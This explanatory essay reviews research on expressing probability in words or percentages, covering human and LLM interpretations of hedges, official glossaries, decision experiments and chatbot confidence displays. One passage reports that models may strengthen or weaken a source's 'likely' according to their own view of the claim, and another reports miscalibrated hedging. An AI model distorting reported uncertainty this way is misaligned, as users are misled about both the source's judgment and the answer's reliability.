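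This does bias readers in one direction, though. If a model writes "unlikely" where people would use a word that implies a slightly higher chance, its readers will underestimate the probability. Petridis and colleagues point out that this falsely reassures readers about a side effect and makes them needlessly pessimistic about a recovery.

Newer models do not reliably match people better than older ones. In the USC study, GPT-3.5 was closer to people than GPT-4 on several phrases. Petridis and colleagues found that using a larger model or asking the model to explain its answer did not reliably remove the upward shift, although the largest deviations came from two small open models, Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B.

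Larger models are more consistent with themselves. In a second test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. The average gap between the two numbers was 4.6 points for GPT-5, 7.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.5 for GPT-5.5, so consistency did not steadily improve between versions. The much smaller GPT-5.4 nano had an average gap of 27 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time.

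This consistency is useful when one program acts on another's words. If GPT-5.5's errors are roughly bell-shaped, another copy of the model reading its words would lose about 0.16 percent of L, including the loss from rounding. The human readers of the official terms lost 0.8 percent. The loss might be larger between two different models.

These tests presented the words on their own, but in real use they are attached to claims. In an experiment cited by Petridis and colleagues, Catarina Belem and colleagues found that models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it came with a statement they took to be true than with one they took to be false. People showed the same bias, but much more weakly. An AI adviser that summarises a report may therefore strengthen or weaken an expert's "likely" according to its own view of the claim, and the user could not tell the expert's opinion from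 the AI's.

A model's words can also mislead because they don't match how often it is right. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o include phrases of uncertainty in its answers to science questions, then fitted to each phrase the number that best predicted whether the answer was correct. The fitted value for "almost certain" was 68 percent, compared with 92 in the human ratings, and for "very likely" it was 36 percent, compared with 85. These gaps show poor calibration, but not that GPT-4o interprets "very likely" as 36 percent. The individual values are also unreliable, since "likely" was fitted at 0 and "can" got exactly the same value as "very likely", which suggests that the fit had few examples of each.

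None of the people surveyed were told that an AI had chosen the words. Other work that Petridis and colleagues cite suggests that people may be too trusting when they know they are reading an AI's words. Users overestimated how often language models were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

### Why a glossary helps less than expected

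Defining each word doesn't ensure that people hear the intended probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for the world's governments, defines "likely" as more than 66 percent and "very likely" as more than 90 percent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to put numbers on such terms in sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. The answers differed significantly from the official meanings even when people had the definitions in front of them.

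Later studies found the same problem. Budescu reported at an IPCC meeting in Oslo that the public in every sample read the panel's statements as much closer to 50 percent than the authors intended (IPCC 2016). In one study that Wintle and colleagues cite, people put "likely" at 54 percent on average. The middle of the IPCC's range is 83 percent, and that 29-point gap would cause a loss of 4.2 percent of L, before counting any disagreement among readers.

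Many readers don't look up what a probability word means, even when they have a glossary. Wintle and colleagues gave one group a link to the official US table beside each of eight sentences. Only 47 percent of the group clicked on it, and those who did used it for an average of two sentences. The group's best estimates fell inside the official range 64 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a group that had no table. Printing the range in brackets after the word raised the figure to 82 percent.

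Even then, almost one estimate in five was outside a range printed in the same sentence. Readers seem reluctant to give up a word's ordinary meaning. Those who saw the ranges still tended to read "likely" and "unlikely" as more extreme than the official definitions. Training may not solve this either, since weather forecasters who have learned to link certain words to certain numbers still translate them differently when the context changes.

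Some glossaries are also hard to use. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a 95 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and a reader may reasonably assume that "likely" stops at 90. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that some readers put the IPCC's terms in the wrong order. Organisations also define the same word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 60 to 90 percent for NATO and 66 to 100 for the IPCC, while the US intelligence agencies use 55 to 80. So neither an AI adviser that has read documents from all three nor its users have a single official meaning to follow.

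A glossary works better if it starts from how people already use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built one from readers' interpretations, and it communicated the intended probabilities better than the IPCC's. Developers can do something similar in training. Eikema and colleagues chose their model's hedges to match the average meanings people gave 35 phrases in a review of earlier studies. This can bring the model's use of a phrase closer to the average reader's, but one user will still take "likely" to mean 60 percent and another 85.

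## Do people make better decisions when they are given numbers?

In most experiments that compare the two formats directly, people do about as well with words as with percentages. Numbers may still help a little, because the losses from using words have so far been estimated at mostly around 1 percent of what is at stake, and an experiment with a few dozen people would usually miss a difference that small. But people in these experiments made far larger mistakes than a vague word would cause, even when they knew the exact probability.

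### Bets on spinners and basketball games

Early comparisons used gambles, where better decisions win more money on average. Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten (1988) had people bid for lotteries after seeing the chances as numbers, pictures or phrases they had supplied earlier. In a review of this research, Wallsten and Budescu report that participants won 1.2 percent more and lost 4.7 percent less with numbers, although their bids were almost identical. Because participants read their own phrases, the experiment left out nearly all of the loss that occurs when a reader interprets a phrase differently from the person who chose it.

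In a 1990 experiment, Budescu and Wallsten had people work in pairs. One person saw a spinner, like the one in a board game, and described the chance of winning in words or as a number. The other could not see the spinner and had to bid for the gamble. The average bid was the same in both formats, but bids based on words had a variance about 2.4 times as large. This should have reduced expected winnings, because a bid can lose money by being too high or too low, but expected winnings were also the same in both formats.

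In Erev and Cohen (1990), four sportscasters used both words and numbers to forecast 27 real events in a basketball game, such as whether one player would outscore another. Thirty-six students then ranked gambles on these events, in sets of eight, knowing only the forecasts and the prizes. They did much better than chance, and equally well with words and numbers. But ranking doesn't require a precise reading of the words. One student may take "likely" to mean 60 percent and another 80 percent, and they will often still put the gambles in the same order.

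Even when words and numbers lead to equally good decisions on average, one format can also work better for particular choices. González-Vallejo, Erev and Wallsten (1994) built sets of gambles in which the larger prizes had the lower chances. People tended to rank the gambles by prize when they read words and by probability when they read numbers, so they did better with words in sets where prizes mattered more and with numbers in sets where probabilities mattered more. Suppose someone must choose between a 90 percent chance of $10, worth $9 on average, and a 40 percent chance of $30, worth $12. They may choose the worse gamble because they see a precise "90 percent". Wallsten and Budescu conclude that people give more weight to the more precise information.

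This could explain a result that favours words. In *Effects of probability mode on preference reversal* (González-Vallejo and Wallsten, 1992), 60 people chose between lotteries and also bid for them. People often contradict themselves in such tasks by choosing one lottery and then bidding more for the other. The participants did so significantly less often when the chances were given in words rather than numbers.

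In one experiment, Tsao and Wallsten paid people for estimating how many times out of 100 an event would happen. Words and numbers worked equally well when there were two possible outcomes, but numbers had a clear advantage when there were four. People seem to judge a chance against the number of alternatives, so "even chance" can mean 50 percent with two outcomes and 25 percent with four. An AI adviser could cause the same confusion if it answered in words when asked which of four suppliers will fail first.

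### The price of a lottery ticket

A more recent experiment found that people value a good chance less when they read it in words. For *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) recruited 200 people in Britain online. Each person drew five lottery tickets that could pay 200 pence or nothing. Of the 200 people, 51 read the chances as percentages, and the other 149 read IPCC phrases, such as "likely" for 75 percent.

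For each ticket, participants named the lowest price they would accept. A computer then made a random offer between 0 and 200 pence and bought the ticket if the offer was higher than that price. The seller received the offer, not the named price, so the best strategy was to name what the ticket was worth.

The game works like the model with evenly spread decision thresholds, because the random offer serves as the threshold. Suppose all offers are equally likely and the seller wants to win as much as possible on average. If a ticket has a chance p of winning and the seller prices it at a share r of the prize, the seller loses (r − p)²/2 of the prize on average. The last two columns of the table apply this formula to each group's average price. This leaves out the losses from differences between people, so the real losses were larger.

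| Chance of winning | Fair price | Average price, numbers | Average price, words | Loss, numbers | Loss, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2p | 75p | 76p | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 50p | 98p | 89p | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 100p | 120p | 109p | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 150p | 154p | 140p | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 198p | 173p | 163p | 0.8% | 1.5% |

For the three better chances, people who read words set prices 10 to 13 pence lower, but none of these differences was significant at the usual 5 percent level. To remove the effect of misreading, Bodenberger and Thommes then kept only the people whose own translation of a phrase was close to the intended number, and weighted them to match the other group in age and sex. The gap was now 14 pence at 50 percent and 23 pence at 75 percent, both significant. At 99 percent it was 6 pence, which could be chance.

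The researchers' explanation is ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer a known chance to an unknown one. Someone who guesses that "likely" means 75 percent can't be sure the guess is right, and so pays less for the ticket. A person who would have named the fair price but lowers it by 23 pence loses 0.7 percent of the prize. The quiz takers' misreadings of "likely" would cost about as much, so translating a vague word into the right number may remove only part of the harm it causes.

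The 23 pence gap is probably an overestimate. The study had too few participants to reliably detect a gap smaller than about 29 pence at that chance of winning, and significant results from small studies tend to overstate the true difference. For the 50 percent ticket, which both groups overpriced, the lower average price in the group given words was closer to the fair price. Over all five tickets, the losses in the table average 2.2 percent of the prize for numbers and 2.1 percent for words.

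The largest mistake was overpricing, and it had little to do with the format. People asked about 75 pence for a ticket worth 2 pence, even when they knew that it had a 1 percent chance of winning. Those who scored well on a numeracy test asked for less, but an exact probability did not help the average participant value the ticket correctly.

### Whether to salt the roads

The results look better for numbers in experiments on weather. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided over a series of nights whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast of the lowest temperature and advice from a decision aid. A good decision in such a task means salting the roads when the risk of ice justifies the cost. *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) summarises a series of experiments in which numerical chances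 helped people tell whether a situation called for precautions. The benefit did not depend on higher education or special abilities.

The weather studies' results differ from those of the gambling experiments in large part because the weather studies mostly compared forecasts that included a probability with forecasts that gave no uncertainty. Suppose salting a road costs $1,000 and leaving an icy road unsalted costs $6,000, so salting is worthwhile if the chance of ice is above about 17 percent. A manager who hears only that the low will be 34°F has to guess that chance. If the forecast gives a 30 percent chance of ice, the manager can tell that salting is worthwhile. The official term "unlikely" would lead to the same decision if the manager knew that it means 20 to 45 percent. These experiments are therefore good evidence that an adviser should express uncertainty, but weaker evidence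 that it should do so in numbers.

### Do numbers create an illusion of rigour?

Intelligence agencies have defended vague words by arguing that a percentage looks more scientific than the judgment behind it. In a 2007 estimate, US intelligence agencies wrote that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) drew three predictions from this worry in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*: numbers would make people more willing to act, strengthen their reactions to both good and bad odds, and make them less interested in waiting for more information.

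The researchers tested the predictions on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and on 1,458 people recruited online. Participants read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike, with the chances given either in words or in numbers. They then rated their support for acting and for waiting, each on a seven-point scale.

All three predictions failed. Numbers lowered the online participants' support for acting by an average of 0.45 points. Among the 208 officials who read three scenarios, the drop was only 0.10 points and could be due to chance. Among the other 199 officials, who read one version of the hostage rescue, numbers lowered support for acting from 5.3 to 4.5 and raised support for waiting from 3.1 to 4.1. Numbers did not make people more willing to act even when the odds were good.

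The scenarios had no right answer, so more caution doesn't show that the decisions were better. The numbers may also have made the plan look worse than the words did. In the version that all the officials in the second group read, "likely" corresponded to 65 percent and "very likely" to 80, which gave the rescuers a 52 percent chance of bringing the hostages home. Someone who read the words as the people in Kucharski's quiz did would have put the chance at about 62 percent. The risk of harming civilians was 35 percent in numbers and "unlikely" in words, which the quiz takers took to mean 19 percent on average.

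Misreading could therefore explain much of the extra support for the plan described in words. If the analysts meant 65 and 35 percent, only the officials who saw numbers were judging the right plan, which is a point in favour of numbers. Misreading could also help explain why words had the opposite effect on the lottery tickets, because people took "likely" to mean 69 percent on average, less than the 75 percent that the other group saw.

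Both versions also warned that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. That warning may have kept readers from thinking the judgments were more rigorous than they were. An AI adviser often gives a figure like "65 percent" without such a warning.

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues tested what happens when people must produce the probabilities themselves, which the tournament could not show. They randomly assigned the 208 officials and 1,561 online participants to answer questions about world affairs with either percentages or seven phrases. Brier scores were 14 percent worse with percentages among the officials and 11 percent worse online, mainly because people using numbers gave more extreme answers. The gaps shrank to 6 and 4 percent when the researchers scored the phrases by their published everyday meanings. The better half of participants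 showed no significant difference. Asking weak forecasters for a number can therefore make them more overconfident and give their readers less accurate forecasts.

### AI advice with hedges or percentages

When an AI system gives the advice, a better decision usually means accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a person telling an AI which puzzle pieces to place. The participants judged whether the AI had picked the right piece and chose how they would respond. When they saw only the AI's usual message, they accepted 78 percent of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

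Another group saw messages in which the AI described its piece precisely and expressed doubt about its wrong moves. It accepted only 36 percent of the wrong moves but still accepted 74 percent of the right ones. A few words of doubt and a better description can evidently change decisions a great deal without any percentage.

No real adviser could hedge that accurately, though, because the researchers knew the answers and added doubt only to wrong moves. They also placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which separated right moves from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. People deferred to these hedges too, but did not make better decisions. Replacing "I'm not sure" with "55 percent" would not have helped, because the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to which moves were wrong.

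Percentages can also influence people's decisions without improving them. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described by Poelitz and colleagues, users who saw an AI's confidence scores accepted its high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones. People should use such scores this way, but the users' decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

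Someone choosing between an AI's answer and their own should follow whichever is more likely to be right. If they would be right 55 percent of the time on their own, they should follow the AI whether it is 60 or 90 percent sure. If its confidence drops to 52 percent, overruling it improves their chances by only 3 percentage points. A precise number therefore helps this person little, but it is more useful to someone with a better alternative, such as a reliable source or a colleague who knows the subject.

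### Marking uncertainty in parts of an answer

An AI's answer often contains several claims, so a developer must also decide whether to mark uncertainty for the whole answer or for its parts. This choice is separate from how precisely the uncertainty is expressed, since an AI could attach "70 percent" to a whole answer or "probably" to every sentence in it.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested how showing uncertainty affects people's decisions. The participants were 192 American graduates who did not work in medicine. They answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. Half of the prepared answers were wrong, but participants could follow links and search the web before deciding. One group of 48 saw no indication of uncertainty. Of the other three groups, one saw a percentage for the whole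 answer, one saw a percentage for each step of the reasoning, and one saw shading on individual words, with a percentage for any word they pointed at.

Shading the AI's words to show uncertainty made people agree with it more often, 73 percent of the time compared with 67 percent in the group that saw no uncertainty. People who saw the shading also agreed with its wrong answers more often, 57 percent of the time compared with 52, though that difference on its own could be chance. The shading was based on the probability the model gave each word, which depends partly on how predictable the wording is, so a fluent mistake may get very little shading.

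Showing people a percentage for each step did not change how often they agreed with the AI, but they checked its answers less. They followed a link on 32 percent of questions instead of 56, and searched the web on 25 percent instead of 34. Their remaining checks were better aimed, since they searched on 34 percent of the questions the AI got wrong and 16 percent of those it got right. The group that saw no uncertainty did not check wrong answers significantly more often. Checking less did not save a measurable amount of time.

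None of the formats made people significantly more accurate. The group that saw no uncertainty gave the right answer 66 percent of the time, and the others between 62 and 65 percent. The model's uncertainty estimates were probably too poor to help. Such estimates are often overconfident, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers by how good their estimates were. Each format also used a different method to estimate and display uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences. The experiment had no verbal version, so it does not directly compare words with numbers.

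A study by Kim and colleagues found that the wording of a hedge can affect how much people rely on an AI's wrong answers. "I'm not sure, but..." reduced that reliance more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. Assigning each hedge a single number would not capture this difference.

### Why some of the gain disappears

One reason people may gain less from numbers than they could is that they partly ignore them. Wallsten and Budescu report that people treat even a number as somewhat vague when it comes from someone else. In experiments, people read other people's probability phrases as closer to 50 percent than the speaker intended. Wallsten and Budescu assume that the same happens with numbers, but they haven't measured it. If a reader acts as if "90 percent" meant 82 percent, the average regret is 0.08²/2, or 0.3 percent of L. That is three times what the calibrated AI adviser described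 earlier lost by rounding to the official US terms.

Discounting a number can be sensible if the adviser has often been wrong. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found that whether people accepted an AI's answers depended more on its observed accuracy than on its stated confidence.

People can also give a number too much weight. The people who ranked gambles by probability lost money when the prizes mattered more. A manager may likewise focus on a 90 percent chance that a project will succeed and give too little thought to how small the profit would be.

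A third problem is that many people don't know their decision threshold. The firm considering flood protection can calculate its threshold from two prices, but the officials judging the hostage rescue had no agreed way to weigh the hostages' lives against those of soldiers and civilians. If people don't know whether a plan is worth trying at a 40 percent chance of success or only at 60 percent, they gain little from hearing "52 percent" instead of "about even". Numbers should help most when the costs are clear and the same decision comes up repeatedly, as with salting roads.

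It is therefore unclear how much of the theoretical gain people realise. The estimates in the previous section imply that an adviser who replaced the official terms with percentages would save about 0.8 percent of the stakes if everyone used the percentages perfectly. The gambling experiments are too small to rule out a gain of that size, but most of their average gains are closer to zero. A cautious assumption is that people without help realise less than half of the theoretical gain. A program that compares each percentage with a fixed threshold can realise all of it, as long as the percentages are calibrated.

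## What do words do better, and can an answer give both?

If people gain less than 0.4 percent of the stakes from getting percentages instead of words, even a modest advantage of words could outweigh it. Defenders of words say that they are easy to use, fit conversation, hint at what to do, suit vague evidence and avoid false precision. Each claim has some merit, but several of these benefits go to the speaker rather than the person who has to decide.

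### Ease and tact

English speakers learn "maybe" at about four and a half, "likely" at about six and "percentage" at about ten, according to figures that Juanchich and Sirota (2020) cite in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* That might explain why adults so often choose words. Juanchich and Sirota interviewed 55 people about uncertain things. The interviewees used words without numbers in 83 percent of answers about facts they did not know, such as whether the luster is a Norwegian fish, and in 75 percent of answers about what another person would do, but in only 36 percent of answers about dice or cards. A written survey of about 200 people showed the same pattern.

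In a third experiment, the researchers showed people the chance of each event on a pie chart. The differences between kinds of question almost vanished, and people used only words in 42 percent of their answers. People therefore seem to choose words largely because they have no definite probability in mind. A language model that has already estimated 70 percent is more like the people who saw the pie chart. Eikema and colleagues trained one model in both formats and concluded that numbers are not much harder for a model to learn than words.

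Words are also harder to combine than probabilities. According to the review by Dhami and Mandel, people make more mistakes when they average or multiply probabilities expressed in words, and they more often admit to guessing. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, found that people who hear "60 percent" from two advisers usually settle near 60 percent, but people who hear "likely" from two advisers conclude that the event is "very likely". Becoming more confident can be right if the advisers have independent evidence. Starting from even odds, if two independent pieces of evidence would each justify 60 percent, together they justify 69 percent. But two chatbots that read the same news reports provide little independent evidence, so someone who consults both may become more confident without good reason.

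The case for words is stronger in conversation. To use Juanchich and Sirota's example, it is kinder to tell an employee "I may have to let you go" than "there is a 25 percent chance that I have to let you go". But tact can mislead. Dhami and Mandel describe a study in which people had to tell a friend that his or her shares had a 50 percent chance of losing value. Those who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to use phrases such as "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform were more likely to say "evenly probable". Other research found that how people interpreted such tactful phrases predicted whether they intended to sell. Dhami and Mandel accept that words may be ideal for most everyday talk, where little depends on the exact chance.

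### Hints about what to do

Words can imply a recommendation, because "unlikely" makes readers think of an event not happening, while "a 20 percent chance" draws attention to the possibility that it will. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested how this affects an adviser's reputation.

In the first experiment, 258 Americans and Canadians imagined asking a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser called a large rise in its price "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it a chance of about 20 or 70 percent. Participants imagined following the forecast, learned whether they had gained or lost money, and rated how accurate the adviser was, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future. A second experiment repeated this with 601 people and chances of 25 and 75 percent.

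The format made no difference to the adviser's credibility when the forecast chance was high. When the chance was low and the stock rose anyway, advisers who had given a number kept more credibility than those who had said "unlikely", by 0.80 standard deviations in the larger experiment. When the stock fell, those who had said "unlikely" had more credibility, by 0.46 standard deviations.

If a calibrated adviser gives many stocks a 25 percent chance of rising, three in four will not rise, as the forecast implied. Weighting the two results by those odds gives "unlikely" an average advantage of about 0.15 standard deviations. Advisers who care about their reputation therefore have a small incentive to use words for low chances, but their clients gain nothing from it. A single outcome is very weak evidence of whether 25 percent was the right forecast. Collins and Mandel found that the size of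 the forecast's error explained nothing more about credibility once they had accounted for whether the implied recommendation turned out well.

In the second experiment, verbal forecasts conveyed a recommendation more clearly than numerical ones did, but conveyed a probability less clearly. A user who wants to know what to do may therefore prefer words. But the right action depends on the user's decision threshold, which the adviser may not know. Suppose a supplier has a 20 percent chance of collapsing, which would cost a firm $10 million, and the firm can avoid the risk by switching suppliers for $1 million. "A collapse is unlikely" sounds like advice to stay, but staying has an expected cost of $2 million.

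Collins and Mandel recommend separating forecasts from advice, with a number for the forecast and a reasoned argument for the advice. An AI adviser could write, "There is a 20 percent chance that the supplier will collapse. Switching would cost a tenth as much as a collapse, so I would switch."

Numbers need some explanation. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, argues that decision makers often lack the background to interpret an expert's analysis, so experts should convey its gist, meaning the bottom line in context. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that patients often take a score of 20 percent or more on FRAX, a fracture risk calculator, to be low or intermediate, although it counts as high. Telling them "20 percent, which is high for this kind of risk" would help. Telling them "unlikely", the official American term for a 20 to 45 percent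 chance, would add to their false reassurance. Broniatowski's argument is a good reason to explain a number in words, but not to replace it with a verbal probability.

### Vague evidence and false precision

Dhami (2018) reports in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* that Canadian intelligence analysts have resisted numbers partly because they find it hard to calculate a probability when the facts are unclear, and partly because they fear that a figure will mislead readers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) similarly argues that speakers in general can rarely compute an exact probability, and that words let them give a rough one.

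However, words are often less precise than the speaker's own judgment. The same paper cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent. A speaker who thinks an event has a 30 to 50 percent chance conveys much less than they know by calling it "possible".

Numbers can be vague too. Many experiments on preferences offered people a choice between a vague word and an exact percentage, so they could not show whether people preferred words or vagueness. Juanchich and Sirota describe three studies by Du and colleagues that avoided this problem by offering a choice between, for instance, "possible" and "a likelihood of 30%–40%". On average, most people chose the numbers.

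Rounding is another remedy for false precision. An adviser who doubts that the evidence separates 68 percent from 72 can say "about 70 percent". Rounding to the nearest 10 points loses far less accuracy than most words do. Friedman and colleagues also found little support, among the national security officials they studied, for the fear that percentages make readers reckless.

It is hard to measure the accuracy of an adviser who says "possible" instead of giving a probability. Some researchers suspect that speakers like vague words because nobody can prove the speaker wrong, but the evidence for that motive is thin. The basketball experts studied by Erev and Cohen did not choose words over numbers more often when their listeners had money at stake and might blame them.

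### Readers who are weak at maths

Dhami and Mandel find little sign that people with low numeracy, or skill with numbers, do better with words than with numbers. Doctors and other experts sometimes avoid percentages because they think these people won't understand them. People with low numeracy do worse with numbers than more numerate people do, but that would justify using words only if they did better with words.

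More numerate people are also better at using words for probability. They distinguish more sharply between different terms, interpret them more consistently across subjects, and follow official glossaries more closely. One early study suggests that less numerate people have a vaguer understanding of the terms. In another study, precise numbers did not harm the performance of people with extremely low numeracy compared with those with extremely high numeracy. In a third, more numerate people remembered numerical information about a medicine better, but numeracy was unrelated to how understandable or useful people found the information, or to whether they intended to take the medicine.

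Numbers can still be hard to understand. Dhami and Mandel note that one of the studies behind these results had a fairly numerate sample. *Beyond Fracture Probability* describes widespread "statistical illiteracy" among patients and physicians, who often misinterpret conditional probabilities, such as the chance that someone with a positive test has the disease. Physicians did far better when researchers gave them the same information as counts of people.

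Patients can make much larger errors about risk when they read words instead of numbers. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 120 people taking statins estimated the chance of side effects. Those who read that a side effect was "common" estimated 34 percent on average, while those who read the equivalent number estimated 8 percent. For "rare", the averages were 18 and 2 percent. A patient who would accept a 10 percent risk but not a 30 percent one might refuse the drug because of the wording.

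### Speakers like words and listeners like numbers

Juanchich and Sirota describe a 1993 survey by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues in which 45 percent of people said they usually preferred to express their own opinions in words, but 70 percent preferred to receive other people's as numbers. Many speakers follow their own preference. In one study, family doctors gave patients a numerical estimate of their heart risk in only 11 percent of 70 consultations. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 guides that help patients choose a treatment. All used phrases such as "small chance" and 160 also used numbers, but 49 had at least one section that described risk only in words.

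Patients and the public usually want numbers, either alone or with words. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews 12 groups who were asked about their preferences, and in 10 of them a majority wanted this. Exceptions include an older study of patients, in which 35 percent preferred words and 32 percent preferred numbers.

Speakers' and listeners' preferences differ less when more is at stake. For example, doctors' preference for words weakens when a side effect is severe. Dhami and Mandel conclude that both sides prefer precise numbers "when it really matters".

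Language models learn mostly from what speakers have written, so their usual wording probably reflects speakers' preferences more than listeners'. But people don't necessarily make better decisions with the format they prefer, and their preference may change when a number appears under a chatbot's answer.

### What a percentage under an answer means

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs in which a chatbot displayed its confidence in an answer about a medicine. Most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more exact, but they did not agree on what the percentage measured.

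Some took it to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so it didn't need checking again. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

These readings lead to different decisions. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and carries the label "85 percent". A user who takes this as the chance that the whole answer is right will probably accept all 20 claims. A user who takes it as the share of correct claims will expect three mistakes and may look for them. A user who takes it as a measure of how closely the answer follows its source learns nothing about whether the source is right.

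"High confidence" is just as ambiguous, so the problem comes more from not saying what the percentage refers to than from using a percentage. "There is an 85 percent chance that this dose matches the manufacturer's instructions" would be much clearer.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was either correct or incorrect, and it came with one of five indicators or with none. The indicators included a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%) and icons of the sources.

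People who saw a percentage reported the lowest initial trust, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the groups that saw confidence labels or source icons, not with the group that saw no indicator. The significant differences were small, at 0.13 standard deviations for the labels and 0.16 for the icons. A random person from the label group would report more trust than a random person from the percentage group about 54 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The differences between indicators disappeared when the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct.

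This experiment measured impressions of a single screenshot, and nobody had to act on the answer. Lower trust could be an improvement when the answer is wrong. The indicator could not have helped anyone tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because high and low confidence appeared with both. The results give developers reason to expect slightly less favorable first reactions to percentages, but not worse decisions.

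People's trust fell more after a wrong answer given with high confidence than it rose after a right answer given with low confidence. Developers who display confidence therefore need to make sure it is accurate, whatever the format.

### Putting the number beside the word

Printing a number next to the word seems to offer the benefits of both. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared this with words alone and numbers alone in an experiment with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States.

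Participants saw NATO's table of five probability terms, in which "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent and "likely" means 60 to 90 percent. They then read a scenario involving 1,000 displaced civilians, in which a senior intelligence analyst forecast either that half would survive or that half would die. One group read that this was "likely" or "unlikely", another read the word followed by its range, and a third read only the range. Participants could reopen the table before giving their best estimate of the probability the analyst meant and the lowest and highest values the analyst might have had in mind.

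The results below are for the 902 people who saw the full table. Some of those who read only the word saw a version of the table without the numbers, which made no significant difference to their best estimates. Overlap is the share of a person's own range, from lowest to highest, that lay inside NATO's range.

| What people read | Best estimate inside NATO's range | Average distance from its midpoint | Overlap with NATO's range | Answered 49–51% |
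|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 40% | 20.6 points | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 14.1 points | 72% | 9% |
| Range alone | 69% | 15.0 points | 75% | 6% |

Giving both the word and the range worked much better than giving the word alone, but did not differ significantly from giving the range alone on any of the three measures of agreement (last two rows).

The group that read only words gave median estimates at or near 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely". About 11 percent of this group gave roughly 50 percent as their best, lowest and highest estimates, compared with 0.3 percent in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people cannot turn a probability word into a number, and they found no link between this difficulty and numeracy. The forecast's reference to "half of these civilians" may also have prompted some answers of 50 percent. All three groups read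 that phrase, but only the words-only group had no range to base its estimates on.

Just over half of the participants reopened NATO's table. This improved agreement with the table among those who had read only the word, but they still did worse than the groups that read a range. People with better numeracy or verbal reasoning agreed with the table more closely, which is further evidence that a glossary is a poor aid for readers who struggle with numbers.

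If the analyst meant the midpoint of each range, an average error of 20.6 points implies an average regret of at least 2.1 percent of L. With the range alone, the minimum is 1.1 percent. Both figures cover only losses from misreading in an artificial test. About three in ten participants who read a range gave a best estimate outside it, even though they could see the range while they answered.

Adding a word to a number can do harm. Yang and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers gave 339 people the frequencies of side effects of paclitaxel, a cancer drug, either as numbers alone or as numbers with words. People who saw both the word and the number gave higher estimates for every side effect, significantly so for four of them. Medicine leaflets call a side effect "common" if it affects up to 1 in 10 patients, which is much rarer than most readers would guess from the word. "Likely"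 did no such harm in Mandel and Irwin's experiment, perhaps because its everyday meaning, about 73 percent in Kucharski's quiz, falls inside NATO's range. A word is probably harmless if people would already take it to mean roughly the number beside it, but then it also adds little.

An adviser who wants to use both a word and a number should put the number first. The *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites an experiment that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, people tended to associate the forecast with outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, as they did with "unlikely" alone. This tendency disappeared when the number came first. Dhami and Mandel report that advisers who put the word first also lost more credibility after a mistake.

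### One forecast in eight forms

Suppose an AI adviser estimates a 70 percent chance that a shipment of parts will arrive by 31 March. It could tell the buyer in any of these ways.

| Form | Wording | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Word | The parts will probably arrive by 31 March. | Readers attach different numbers to "probably". |
| Percentage | There is a 70 percent chance that the parts will arrive by 31 March. | Some readers won't know whether that is good enough. |
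| Word, then number | The parts will probably (70 percent) arrive by 31 March. | The word can outweigh the number. |
| Number, then word | There is a 70 percent chance that the parts will arrive by 31 March, so they probably will. | The word adds little. |
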